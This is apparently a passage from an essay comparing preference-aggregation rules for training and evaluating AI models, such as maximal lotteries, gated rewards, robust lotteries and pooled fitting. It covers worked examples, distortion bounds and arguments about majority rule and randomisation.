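The methods differ most clearly in cycles. In the symmetric cycle, the gated rewards tie, so training doesn't change the model's distribution. If group A's scale rises from 3 to 3.1, red's gated reward exceeds blue's by 0.033, and training from a uniform start with β = 100 makes the model answer red 96% of the time. The maximal lottery for the same groups gives red 33.5%, green 33.5% and blue 33.1%.

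### Weighted lotteries in AI evaluation

The closest existing counterpart to a gate over majority margins is a method for ranking AI models rather than training them. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat each model as a candidate and compute a margin matrix for each group of users. They then take a weighted sum of the matrices, as a gate that averages choice probabilities would.

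One of their examples shows how sensitive the lottery is to the weights. Among English-language users, model 1 beats models 2 and 3, and model 2 beats model 3. Spanish-language users have the same preferences except that model 3 beats model 1, which makes a cycle. Every margin within each group is 0.6. If English has weight α, model 1's combined margin over model 3 is 0.6(2α − 1). At α = 0.51, model 1 is the Condorcet winner and gets probability one. At α = 0.49 there is a cycle, and the rule for unequal margins gives models 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 49.5%, 1% and 49.5%. A gate whose weights moved by two percentage points between similar prompts could therefore halve an answer's probability. A gated reward would change only slightly for the same shift, although strong optimisation could magnify the change.

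On votes from the LMArena website, grouped by prompt language, the ordinary maximal lottery assigned all its probability to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been superseded. Voters in different language groups often favoured different models. For the five pairs of models with the most disagreement, two randomly chosen language groups had opposite majorities 42–47% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose a robust lottery, which maximises the worst expected margin over a range of possible weights. With the widest range, the lottery assigned probability to four models. On held-out votes, its lowest win rate across language groups rose, while win rates fell modestly in the groups that were already doing best. The gap between win rates on the votes used for fitting and on held-out votes fell from about 6% to 2%.

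The robust lottery resembles following the worst-off group, but it compares win rates rather than reward levels. The groups' rewards therefore don't need a common zero, and adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change the result. If the colour groups vote without error, group 1 prefers red to everything else and group 2 prefers blue, so the robust lottery over all possible weights is a coin toss between red and blue. Like max-min, it disregards group size. It is also not population-consistency-preserving once there are three or more candidates.

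### How much welfare each rule can lose

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the rules by average utility. It assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a person prefers a to b with probability σ(η(u(a) − u(b))), where the choice precision η is the same for everyone. At η = 3, a person choosing between options with utilities 0 and 1 picks the better one 95% of the time. A rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the rule achieves.

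For a maximal lottery the distortion is

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η))

This is 1.08 at η = 1, 1.66 at η = 3 and almost exactly η/2 for large η. For pooled fitting, the corresponding value is at least about η when η is large, and at most the square of the expression above.

The proof for maximal lotteries replaces the logistic curve with straight lines. Let c = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η, which is the curve's average slope between the smallest and largest possible utility gaps. Its steepest slope, at zero, corresponds to 1/4. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

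σ(η(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ η(u/4 − cv)

If u is larger than v, the left side is at most η(u − v)/4, which is at most η(u/4 − cv) because c is no greater than 1/4. If v is larger, the left side is at most ηc(u − v), which has the same upper bound because cu is no greater than u/4. Let u be the utility of an answer drawn from the maximal lottery, and v the utility of the answer with the highest average. Averaged over annotators and draws, the left side is at least zero because no answer beats the lottery. The lottery's average utility divided by 4 is therefore at least c times the best average, so the distortion is at most 1/(4c), the expression above.

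No rule can improve on this bound if each annotator provides one anonymous comparison and the list may be long. To prove this, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which every comparison splits evenly. With η = 5, a minority of 19.9% values one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the majority values the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. The minority's strong preference exactly cancels the majority's weak one. The special answer has an average value of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the votes don't show which answer is special.

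The proof for maximal lotteries still works when the model must stay close to its starting point, so Nash learning keeps the guarantee relative to the best model within the same distance. Under the same constraint, pooled fitting's loss can grow exponentially with η. Suppose η = 10 and most people value a at 0.1, b at 0 and c at 1, but two people in ten thousand value only b. Against c, b wins very slightly more often than a. If c appears about 22,000 times as often as a or b in the comparisons, those comparisons dominate the fit and b gets a higher reward than a. A starting model that almost never outputs c then learns to output b, which is worth 0.0002 on average, compared with about 0.1 for a. The example requires an extreme mismatch between the comparisons and the model's own answers. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly pooled fitting can do when the comparisons come from the starting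 model.

### Why group data escapes the limit

The lower bound depends on comparisons that nobody can link to each other. If many comparisons come from people known to share the same utilities, a Bradley-Terry fit recovers those utilities up to a constant. In the population with the special answer, a gate with group labels would fit a gap of 5 in the minority's reward and a gap of 0.5 the other way in the majority's. With weights equal to population shares, the special answer leads by

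0.199 × 5 − 0.801 × 0.5 = 0.59

The gate therefore chooses the answer with the highest average utility, and nothing is lost.

Linked comparisons alone don't guarantee this. A Condorcet loser is an answer that loses every majority contest. Even when each annotator makes two or more comparisons, the same lower bound applies to every rule that chooses a Condorcet loser with probability at most one divided by the number of answers, including maximal lotteries and Borda. If the special answer gets slightly less than half the votes in each contest, it becomes a Condorcet loser, and the gate still chooses it. To beat the bound, a developer has to accept that the system will sometimes choose a Condorcet loser.

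The gate also requires correct groups, with uniform preferences within each group and equal choice precision across them. Suppose the minority's utility gap is really 0.1 but its members choose ten times as precisely. Their votes look the same as before, so the gate still picks the special answer, which is now worth 0.02 on average instead of 0.08. The guarantee for maximal lotteries also assumes equal precision, but nothing here would make the lottery favour the special answer. A gate's welfare advantage therefore depends on comparable reward scales, which can't be confirmed from comparisons.

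### Bare majorities, strength of feeling and chance

With two answers, a maximal lottery always picks the one that 51% of annotators prefer, while a random dictatorship picks it 51% of the time. Brandl and colleagues defend this by arguing that the two consistency axioms require it. Suppose half the annotators rank red first and half rank one wording of blue first, while a third of all annotators, all of them red supporters, prefer a second wording of blue to the first. Random dictatorship never picks the second wording because nobody ranks it first. But if the two wordings were the only options, it would pick the second a third of the time. Since blue gets half the probability, consistency requires it to pick the second wording a sixth of the time. Majority rule on pairs avoids this inconsistency. Brandl and colleagues also cite a 1977 comparison by Fishburn and William Gehrlein, in which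 simple majority rule gave higher expected voter satisfaction than the proportional lottery.

Neither reply helps a permanent minority much. If all annotators have equal stakes, a 51% majority that always wins satisfies 51% of them on average, while the proportional lottery satisfies 0.51² + 0.49², or 50.02%. Majority rule therefore gains about one percentage point, and if the same people lose on every prompt, only they are worse off for it. A gated reward can favor the minority's preferred response on some prompts, provided the minority's reward gaps are larger there.

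The lottery also does not reflect how strongly people feel, except where stronger feelings make their choices more consistent. The welfare bounds are a good defence of the lottery when comparisons are anonymous, because no other rule can guarantee more welfare. This defence weakens as η grows, and it fails if developers have trustworthy evidence of how strongly people feel, such as comparable ratings or records of harm.

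Maximal lotteries randomise only when there is no Condorcet winner, which partly answers the objection to chance. Brandl and colleagues report that most political elections seem to have one, and that in simulations with up to 30 alternatives, the lottery gave fewer than four of them a positive probability on average. But Condorcet winners become rarer as the number of alternatives grows. In one simulation with 15 voters, the share of elections that had one fell from 98% with three alternatives to 59% with 50, and a chatbot has far more possible answers than that. Maura-Rivero and colleagues respond that the lottery still picks from the Smith set, the smallest set of answers whose members each beat every answer outside it. For a summary of the French Revolution, the set might be a collection of good summaries, and drawing one at random would do little harm. When the answers in the set give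 conflicting advice, however, two people who ask the same question can be told opposite things purely by chance.
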